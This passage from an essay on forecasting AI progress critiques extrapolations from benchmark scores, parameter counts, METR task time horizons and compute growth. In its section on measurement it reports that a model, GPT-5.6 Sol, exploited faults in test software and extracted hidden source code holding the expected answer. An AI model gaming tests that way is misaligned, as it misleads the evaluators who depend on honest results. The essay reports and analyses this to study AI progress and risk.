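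Turchin cites EFF for a halving time of 1.3 years and an error of 1.5 per cent by the end of 2017, but the EFF data don't support either number. The table in another copy of the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, ends in July 2017 at 2.25 per cent. The halving time was 1.6 years since 2011 but 2.4 years over the last 19 months, so the trend was already slowing when Turchin extended it. In his 2021 review, he uses a different leaderboard, on which the error fell from 7.8 per cent in 2015 to 1.2 per cent in 2020, halving every 1.9 years. He then notes about a year and a half without a new record.

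Progress had to slow because an error rate can't fall below zero, and in practice it stops falling before that. Shakirov mentions that about 0.3 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. An error rate that started at 2.25 per cent in July 2017 and halved every 1.3 years would reach 0.3 per cent in the spring of 2021. After that, a system could improve its score only by copying the labellers' mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports that the best accuracy was 91 per cent in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, apparently under a stricter rule that counts only the first guess.

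The more serious mistake is to treat halving the error rate as doubling ability. Turchin says that network performance "doubled every year", and that some other important areas were 5 to 10 doublings short of human level, so near-human performance could come as early as 2023. He doesn't name the areas. Cutting a system's error rate from 4 per cent to 2 halves the mistakes someone has to correct, but it raises accuracy only from 96 per cent to 98. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the same point with a maths test. If your chance of outscoring someone rises from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent, you haven't gained one unit of mathematical ability at each step, because ability has no natural unit to double.

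### Translation and text prediction

For translation, Turchin used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches that of professional translators. The best English–French score rose from 37 in 2014 to 41 in 2017, and he put the professional level at 50. At that rate, the remaining nine points would take nearly seven years, so his date of 2023 for reaching the professional level was slightly early even on his own numbers. By 2021 the best score was 46.

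A score of 50 would probably not have meant much. Shakirov cites a Chinese–English test on which a human translator scored 35.8 and a network scored 40.1, up from 33.2 before its developers trained it directly on the score. A good translator loses points for choosing different words from the reference translation, so a network trained to match such wording can score higher. Eckersley and Nasser warned that translation quality ultimately depends on human judgement, and noted that Google used human raters to decide whether its system had improved.

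Shakirov's main argument was about perplexity, which measures how unsure a network is about the next word. A perplexity of 27 means that it is as unsure as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely words. In a 1951 paper, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character for a human reader. With 5.5 characters to a word, including the space, $b$ bits per character correspond to a word perplexity of

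$$P = 2^{5.5\,b}.$$

Shakirov used Shannon's lower bound, 0.648 before rounding, to estimate human perplexity at about 12. The best network in his table for Wikipedia text had a perplexity of 27, down from 38 before its developers made it four times larger. He extrapolated from those two points that a network another eight times larger would get below 15, though the same rate of improvement gives 16. He also suggested that a combination of such networks, trained on more text, might get well below 10.

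But Shannon's upper bound gives a human perplexity of 142, and by that measure the networks of 2016 had long since overtaken people. Eckersley and Nasser note that later estimates tend to be near or above that bound. The comparison is rough because the texts differ. Still, the human target was uncertain by a factor of twelve, and networks already well inside that range could barely hold a conversation.

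### Shakirov's date

Shakirov extrapolated from test scores to human-level AI by dividing the brain into functions. He assigned about 70 per cent of the human cortex to vision, speech, tracking objects and learning from reward, and judged that networks already did these at about human level. Image recognition had reached human scores less than three years after its 2012 breakthrough, so he expected reasoning to reach human level less than three years after the first promising neural chatbot, which appeared in 2015.

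This treats a good score on a labelling test as a replacement for the visual cortex, which also lets people find a door handle in the dark or catch a ball. He made a similar leap when he gave networks a mental age. Researchers had estimated how old a child must be to answer various questions about photographs. He matched these ages to the networks' accuracy and put the best network at 4.5 years old in May 2015 and 6.2 in March 2016. At that pace, the best network would reach a mental age of 18 in late 2021. But a network with a mental age of six could do nothing except answer questions about the photographs, and it got about 60 per cent of them right.

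In an appendix, Shakirov gives his personal forecast for human-level AI as a bell curve centred on the end of 2017, with a standard deviation of one year. This implies a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI by May 2016, about when the paper came out, and only about a 1 in 700 chance that it would still not exist at the end of 2020. The forecast failed outright because human-level AI had not arrived by then, whereas the survey forecasts in the previous section lost little credibility when their 10 per cent dates passed. According to Turchin, Shakirov revised his forecast in 2017 to a 70 per cent chance within ten years.

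### Parameters, images and chip neurons

Turchin's other trends concern size. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and he treats each as roughly equal to a synapse, a connection between brain cells. An adult brain has perhaps 100 to 500 trillion of them. Turchin starts with a Google network from 2012 that had learned to recognise cats and had a billion parameters, and ends with a Google translation network from 2016 that had 130 billion. He rounds this to a hundredfold increase in five years, which gives a doubling time of

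$$T = \frac{5}{\log_2 100} \approx 0.75 \text{ years}.$$

To grow from 130 billion to 100 trillion, a network needs

$$\log_2 \frac{100 \times 10^{12}}{130 \times 10^{9}} \approx 9.6 \text{ doublings},$$

which take 7.2 years and give a date of about 2024. For 500 trillion the wait is nine years. If he had used the actual 130-fold growth over four years, he would have got 2022.

The calculation is fine, but the slope depends on only two networks. In 2021 Turchin called the first an outlier, unusually large for its time, and tried other series. Networks on the ImageNet leaderboard grew from 60 million parameters to 14 billion in about eight years, a rate that would take them to 100 trillion in the mid-2030s. That date depends on the largest network, and a line through the next largest, which had 2.4 billion parameters, reaches 100 trillion in the 2040s. Language models gave 2024 again, if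 they kept growing tenfold a year from the 530 billion parameters of Megatron-Turing, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. But that model was only three times the size of GPT-3, released 17 months earlier. Turchin could therefore have used the same method to get any date from 2022 to the 2040s.

The parameter counts were not comparable either. The 130-billion-parameter network and the 14-billion one were both sparse "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of themselves for each input, whereas GPT-3 uses all of its parameters every time. Developers can add parameters to a sparse network without adding much computation for each word or picture. In 2022 a Chinese team reported that its training software, BaGuaLu, could train a sparse network of 174 trillion parameters on a supercomputer. A network with the brain's count was therefore feasible two years earlier than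 forecast, but nothing like human-level AI came of it.

Developers also had less reason to pursue size alone after 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that most large models had been trained on far too little text for their size. They found that developers would make the best use of additional computation by increasing parameters and text in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Megatron-Turing, which was more than seven times larger. After that, a parameter count was a poor guide to what a model could do unless the amount of training data was also known.

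Turchin did consider data separately. He estimated that a child sees about 100,000 hours of "video" in 12 years, or ten billion images at 30 frames a second. This counts nearly every hour of those years, including sleep. The largest image collection he considered, from 2017, had about 300 million pictures with some 375 million labels, and he put the doubling time of such collections at eight months. Five doublings would bring the total to about ten billion in 2021 or 2022. This forecast was almost exactly right, as Google researchers described WebLI, a collection of ten billion images, in 2022. Turchin had also extrapolated that networks would become nearly perfect at recognising images with 100 billion pictures, and he found the two figures surprisingly similar, though they differ by a factor of ten. A child's frames are also mostly near-copies of one another, and children touch and move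 the things they look at, so there was little reason to expect ten billion unrelated web pictures to give a network a child's abilities.

Turchin's earliest date came from IBM's brain-inspired chips, which grew from 256 artificial neurons to 64 million in six years. At about tenfold growth a year, they would match the brain's 100 billion neurons by 2021. In 2024 Intel announced what it called the world's largest system of this kind, Hala Point, with 1.15 billion. Neuron count is also close to meaningless as a measure of ability, because it measures a chip's capacity and not what the chip has been trained to do. Turchin mentions a ten-dollar chip with ten billion synapses that can work in groups of a thousand. Ten such groups would match his lower figure for the number of synapses in the human brain, for about 100,000 dollars. He also cites a claim that the network behind OpenAI Five, which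 played a complex video game, had only 4,000 units of its main type.

### Forecasts from language-model loss

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction. Its attraction for forecasters is that it falls smoothly as developers use more computation. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 fitted a curve on which loss is proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is training compute. If a model's loss is $L$ and the human level is $L_h$, the model needs

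$$M = \left(\frac{L}{L_h}\right)^{1/0.048}$$

times as much compute, and the wait is $\log_2 M$ doublings.

Turchin cites two similar forecasts. In 2021 Matthew Barnett used the entropy of text (its unpredictability, as in Shannon's experiment) to predict a human-level language model in the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty. The essayist Gwern Branwen estimated that human-level performance would take 2.2 million times more compute. He counted this as 22 doublings, which at one every 3.4 months gave a date of 2027. Branwen called that date a little unlikely. Turchin agreed, because that much compute would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2021 prices, and he thought the 2030s more realistic.

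On the GPT-3 curve, halving the loss takes 2.2 million times as much compute, so the forecast is very sensitive to the human target. Shannon's bounds differ by a factor of 2.2, which on this curve corresponds to a factor of about ten million in compute, or 23 doublings. Choosing one bound over the other moves the date by more than six years at Gwern's rapid pace, and by 23 years at one doubling a year. The date from an ordinary exponential trend is much less sensitive to its target.

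Even a forecaster who correctly dated human-level loss would know only when models will predict the next word as well as people do. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares this skill to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise in step with it. The comparison seems right, so a forecaster also needs evidence about which abilities go with which level of loss.

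### The forecasts against the record

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error below 2 per cent | soon after 2016 | came true by 2020 |
| ImageNet error keeps halving every 1.3 years | no end date | slower from 2015, stalled after early 2020 |
| English–French translation reaches 50 BLEU | 2023 | 46 in 2021, slightly behind schedule |
| Chatbots write reasonable stories and discuss things | possibly 2016 | came true four to six years late |
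| Training set of ten billion images | 2021–22 | came true in 2022 |
| Network with 100 trillion parameters | about 2024 | feasible in 2022 for a sparse network; no leading model known to be that large |
| Chip with 100 billion neurons | 2021 | missed; about 1 per cent of that in 2024 |
| Human-level language model (Barnett) | mid-2020s | depends on the definition; fluent text came earlier, human-level AI did not |
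| Human-level performance from scaling (Gwern) | 2027 | still open |
| Human-level AI (Shakirov) | 2021–26 | not by October 2026 |

The forecasts that came true weaken the case for the method as much as those that failed. Image recognition passed the human score, and datasets grew as large as the data a person takes in during childhood, but neither brought human-level AI. The same happened with reading tests. According to Turchin's 2019 article, machines passed the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset in 2018. In his 2021 review they are still below it, apparently because he had switched to another version of the test or another scoring rule.

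One problem with benchmark trends is that people measured the tasks on which AI was improving, so an average of the surviving trends is bound to look faster than progress as a whole. Eckersley and Nasser mainly asked contributors for results at or near the best of their time, and many problems on their list had no measure at all, including learning from a single example, knowing when an answer is uncertain and avoiding harmful side effects. Stanford HAI dropped some benchmarks from its annual report because they had hardly moved. *Plotting Progress in AI* blames fixed benchmarks for how badly people now gauge AI; it was published by Contextual AI, whose researchers had built a test that keeps changing.

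This bias may matter less in forecasts of dangerous AI, because narrow AI can be dangerous too and the fastest trend might be the relevant one. Eckersley and Nasser listed one narrow ability, finding security holes in software, and labelled it potentially unsafe. A planner worried about narrow AI would have learned more from a good measure of that ability than from another year of ImageNet scores.

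The extrapolators were also right about the direction of progress when many experts were not. Shakirov quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, as saying that it might be hundreds of years before there was a chance of "evil killer robots". Shakirov himself predicted that chatbots would become coherent and show some common sense simply because networks got better at predicting text. He was several years too early, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT came about in much the way he described. In 2017 Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from plain-language descriptions a very unsolved problem, and they listed as an open challenge building a single system that could solve every other solved problem on their list. Language models now write programs routinely, and one model can do most of the language tasks on that list. Of the trends that Turchin and Shakirov extended, only text prediction pointed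 to these developments.

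## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI systems complete

Image errors, translation scores and parameter counts have no common unit, so nobody can plot them on one axis to track progress from weak systems to strong ones. In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, proposed a common unit: the time a skilled person needs for the same task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person. A 50 per cent horizon of one hour means that the model has about an even chance of completing a one-hour task. This success rate is unrelated to the quantiles of $F$, which concern the chance of something happening by a given date.

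### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

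The team hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks, the team had to estimate the length itself. Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, using software that let it run commands and see the results. A program marked each attempt, and the team counted it as either a success or a failure.

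For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and the fit determines $h$ and $\beta$. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon. The steepness $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Solving for a success rate of 80 per cent gives

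$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.1 hours, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.8. The same curve would put its 99 per cent horizon at three and a half minutes, but METR does not publish a 99 per cent figure. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

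### From four minutes to two working days

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The last two come from *METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's compilation of METR's results.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
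| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–61 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

These are mostly the record-holders. GPT-5.4, released a month after Opus 4.6, managed only 5.7 hours.

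In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The rows for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so they are probably a little high. This hardly affects a forecast, because a 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks if horizons double every four months.

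The doubling time matters much more, and METR's own estimates of it differ by a factor of two:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The often-quoted doubling time of seven months is for the whole period since 2019. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated it at 207 days, using data up to early 2025. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or roughly four months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models since 2024 on the newer tasks, the estimate is 89 days, and METR gives no interval for it.

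Much of the difference comes from changing the tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which makes the line between them steeper. The rest comes from the choice of endpoints. The horizon doubled about every four and a half months from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, but about every three and a third months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview.

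Still, task horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend predicted. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached about six hours a year later. METR measured a horizon nearly three times as long, which puts the leading model about ten months ahead of the forecast.

METR's most recent capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), states in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

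### When would AI manage a month-long task?

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a target of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours. A model with a horizon of $h$ hours is $\log_2(167/h)$ doublings short of that target.

The starting point is Mythos Preview in April 2026, with a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate (the longest horizon METR considers reliable) or 3.1 hours at 80 per cent.

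| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50 per cent success | 3.4 | 13.5 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 3.1 hours, 80 per cent success | 5.8 | 23 months (March 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |

The four dates span more than two years. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 adds nine and a half months if horizons double quickly and about 17 if they double slowly. With one doubling every 89 days, the 50 per cent date becomes February 2027. The starting point is also uncertain, and the May 2027 date varies by nearly 11 months across the interval for Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues had expected the 50 per cent horizon to pass one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but even the slow doubling now gives an earlier date.

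These forecasts assume a constant doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but a good fit to past data can't rule out a later change in the doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the last, AI systems reach one-month tasks after 12 months instead of 13.5. If each doubling takes 10 per cent longer, perhaps because growth in training compute slows, they reach them after 15 months. For tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours), the wait is 21 months in the accelerating case and 38 in the slowing case. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the curve has a singularity in August 2029, when the projected task length becomes infinite.

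A one-month horizon is therefore close enough that the assumed shape of the curve changes the forecast date by only weeks. If dangerous AI needs a horizon of years, the forecast depends almost as much on that assumed shape as on the data.

### A broader index and a narrower one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. Jaeho Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, so the score rose by about 15 points a year. This is in line with Epoch's own estimates of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The index shows no sign of a slowdown over the past two years, and little sign of further acceleration.

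Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress began to rise faster in 2024, at about the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Much of that training uses problems whose answers a program can check, and Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, though he distrusts the forecasts people make with it. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 to 4.3 months. This favours a doubling time of four months over seven months or 89 days, but only weakly, because the rule comes from the models METR had already tested.

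Both measures mostly cover models that companies have released, and the companies have better ones. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautions that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the public models alone still fit an unchanged trend with one jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. The lag between internal and public models matters for estimating the earliest date because a dangerous system could exist inside a company for months before any outsider measured it.

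A single score also hides differences between abilities. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, a record, but 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Cyberattacks are the only danger with something like an index of their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses METR's method to measure the length of cyber tasks that models complete. *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*, a wiki page, cites the institute for a doubling time of eight months. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models were above its earlier trend, and the institute estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Models would take 27 months to reach cyber tasks ten times as long at the eight-month doubling time, or 14 months if cyber ability now grows as fast as METR's horizon.

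### Too few hard tasks

METR can locate a model's 50 per cent point only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and there are fewer and fewer tasks that models fail. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Just five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

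That is why the intervals widen so much at the bottom of the table. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is too wide to tell whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. He's right about that single model. The Epoch index provides some independent evidence that the four-month pace is real, but not that it's still getting faster.

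Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50 per cent horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the first estimate implies that it will take more than 15 months to reach one month, while the last implies that it has already passed that point. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

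The cheating is also relevant to danger. A system that breaks into the marking software has failed at the task but shown some skill at hacking, and a planner may care more about that skill than about the failure.

Other benchmarks have the same ceiling problem, and some also have faults. Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days from their own tasks over the same period. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. Epoch AI rated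 the benchmark "Flawed" in September. The 70-day figure therefore deserves little weight, but the direction of its bias is unclear because leaked problems raise scores while faulty tests lower them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar puzzles. But the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on software that OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the test's neutral software. As with ImageNet, scores this close to 100 per cent give forecasters no trend to extrapolate.

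METR has started to use other measures. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model faster on a budget. It has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. On the same kind of contest, human contributors spend very roughly 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent of extra speed, while six models had expenditure horizons between zero and 3,300 dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 made no real progress, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent. The expenditure horizon has the advantage of having no ceiling, but it does not yet have a long record to extrapolate from.

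### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, stand alone and can be scored automatically. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that real work is seldom like this. None of the tasks involves dealing with another agent, and very few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues partly tested this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that also holds for work messier than METR could test, messiness delays the forecast date without changing the slope of the trend.

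The delay could be long. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and finds similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, each order of magnitude takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months.

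The human times may be too long or too short. In a small trial on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer a month of work would take someone who knows the project only 9 to 33 hours. On the other hand, as the engineering blog emptysqua.re notes, METR set an eight-hour limit and counted only the people who succeeded. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Leaving out people who were too slow or failed makes a task look shorter than it would be for a typical professional, which also makes the model's horizon look shorter.

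Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead by far more than this. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at their own researchers' tasks. From these data he estimates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Familiarity with the code could explain a good part of the gap, since a company's researchers presumably judge a task's length as insiders, but it accounts for a factor of 18 at most, so it can't explain the whole gap. Going from 16 minutes to a month-long task takes 9.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months from October 2026, it will reach a month in November 2029, about 20 months later than the benchmark-based date for the same success rate.

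He also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend. If he is right about this growth rate, even November 2029 is too early. But four months covers only one expected doubling, and researchers may hand over harder work as the models improve. It therefore seems too soon to replace the benchmark growth rate with this one, though another year of such slow growth would be hard to dismiss.

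METR's November results suggest that AI models struggle with tasks that need judgement a program can't easily check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI would need this kind of judgement to choose its own research direction, but much less of it to search software for security holes, because it can usually test whether an attack works.

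### Reliability, and whether language models are the wrong path

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the graph's premise is flawed. He objects to measuring difficulty by human time and to rating a system by tasks that it gets right half the time. Human time is an imperfect measure because a person may need hours for a tedious task that a computer can do easily. But it predicts success on METR's tasks rather well, since its logarithm accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in models' average success.

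The objection to the 50 per cent success threshold is stronger as a point about usefulness than as a point about the trend. An engineer can't hand over work to a system that fails half the time. But Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80 per cent success (204 days) as at 50 per cent (207 days), so a stricter standard moves the forecast date but barely changes the pace. Some caution is still needed, because an individual model can improve at 50 per cent without improving at 80. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50 per cent horizon of any model at the time, 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, but that its 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes was no better than that of older models.

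An AI system can be dangerous at lower reliability if failed attempts can be repeated without serious consequences. An attacker who can try again unnoticed needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent than that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and varied on the rest, so retrying would have helped only with the last group. A system that must act alone and undetected for weeks would need far better than even odds at each step. Marcus's objection is therefore a stronger reason to expect a delay in long-running rogue AI than in AI that helps a patient human attacker.

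Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the horizon curve must flatten before human-level AI, and the models' weak judgement in METR's latest tests is consistent with this. But he doesn't say at what task length the flattening would start, and METR had seen no slowdown in its horizon data. AI could also be dangerous without reaching human level, so a planner could still need an early date even if LeCun is right.

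### Which horizon would be dangerous?

METR's data do not link a task length of a month, or any other length, to the ability to cause a global catastrophe. No one has timed professionals on such a task. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and did not name a time horizon that would change its judgment.

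An AI system with a short time horizon could still be dangerous. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which is a sensible way to measure difficulty. But someone who can split an attack into one-hour pieces can run a thousand copies of a model at once. People can also do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only for the steps they find too hard. A system with a very long horizon might not be dangerous if it lacks access to laboratories or weapons, or if defenders have equally good AI.

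A forecaster can still turn the trend into a probability by assigning probabilities to a range of values for the unknown threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any of the ten doublings from 16 hours to about 16,000 hours (eight working years), and the horizon doubles every four months, the median date is 20 months after April 2026. The 5 per cent date is two months after April, in June 2026, which has already passed. A seven-month doubling time makes the median 15 months later and the 5 per cent date six weeks later. If the forecaster instead assumes that no horizon shorter than a month of work is dangerous, and keeps the same upper limit, the 5 per cent date at the four-month doubling time moves to July 2027. The early tail therefore depends less on the doubling time than on the shortest horizon the forecaster considers dangerous, which has to be estimated from evidence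 about what AI systems can actually be used to do.

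## Growth in computing power for AI

Test scores, network sizes and time horizons all rose while developers used more computation, so a forecaster might do better to extrapolate computation itself. It has a natural unit, the FLOP (one arithmetic operation), and outsiders can estimate it from the number and price of chips. But "computing power" can mean several quantities that grow at very different rates.

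| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the largest chips (Moore's law) | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

The last three rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Over six years, the first rate gives an eightfold increase and the last gives an increase of more than 15,000-fold.

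Transistor counts are the least useful of these for AI. Turchin cites a chip with 21 billion transistors from 2017 and one with 2.6 trillion from 2021, an increase equivalent to doubling every seven months. Most of that increase comes from the second chip's larger area, because Cerebras made it from a whole wafer of silicon, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips.

### What makes a training run larger

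Suppose a developer trains a model on $N$ chips, each with a top speed of $P$ FLOP per second, for $T$ seconds, and achieves a share $U$ of the top speed. The training compute is

$$C = N \times P \times U \times T.$$

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimates the computation used to train AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. AlexNet's developers trained it for about five and a half days on two graphics cards (GPUs), each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. OpenAI assumed that the GPUs ran at a third of that speed, which gives a total of about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. OpenAI got nearly the same answer by counting the operations for each image.

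Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor's slide deck, cites Epoch's finding that this comes from using 1.6 times as many chips each year, each 1.6 times as fast. The computing power used in training runs has grown fivefold a year, so the remaining factor of two has to come from longer runs, fuller use of the machines and less precise arithmetic. Longer runs alone can't explain it, because GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020, and if the length had doubled every year, a run in 2025 would have taken 64 weeks.

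Training compute equals the amount spent on a run times the FLOP each dollar buys, so its growth can also be split into these two factors. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Together these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth and larger budgets for the rest. The exact split is uncertain, because an older estimate by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) has costs rising 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

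### Turchin's claim about Moore's law

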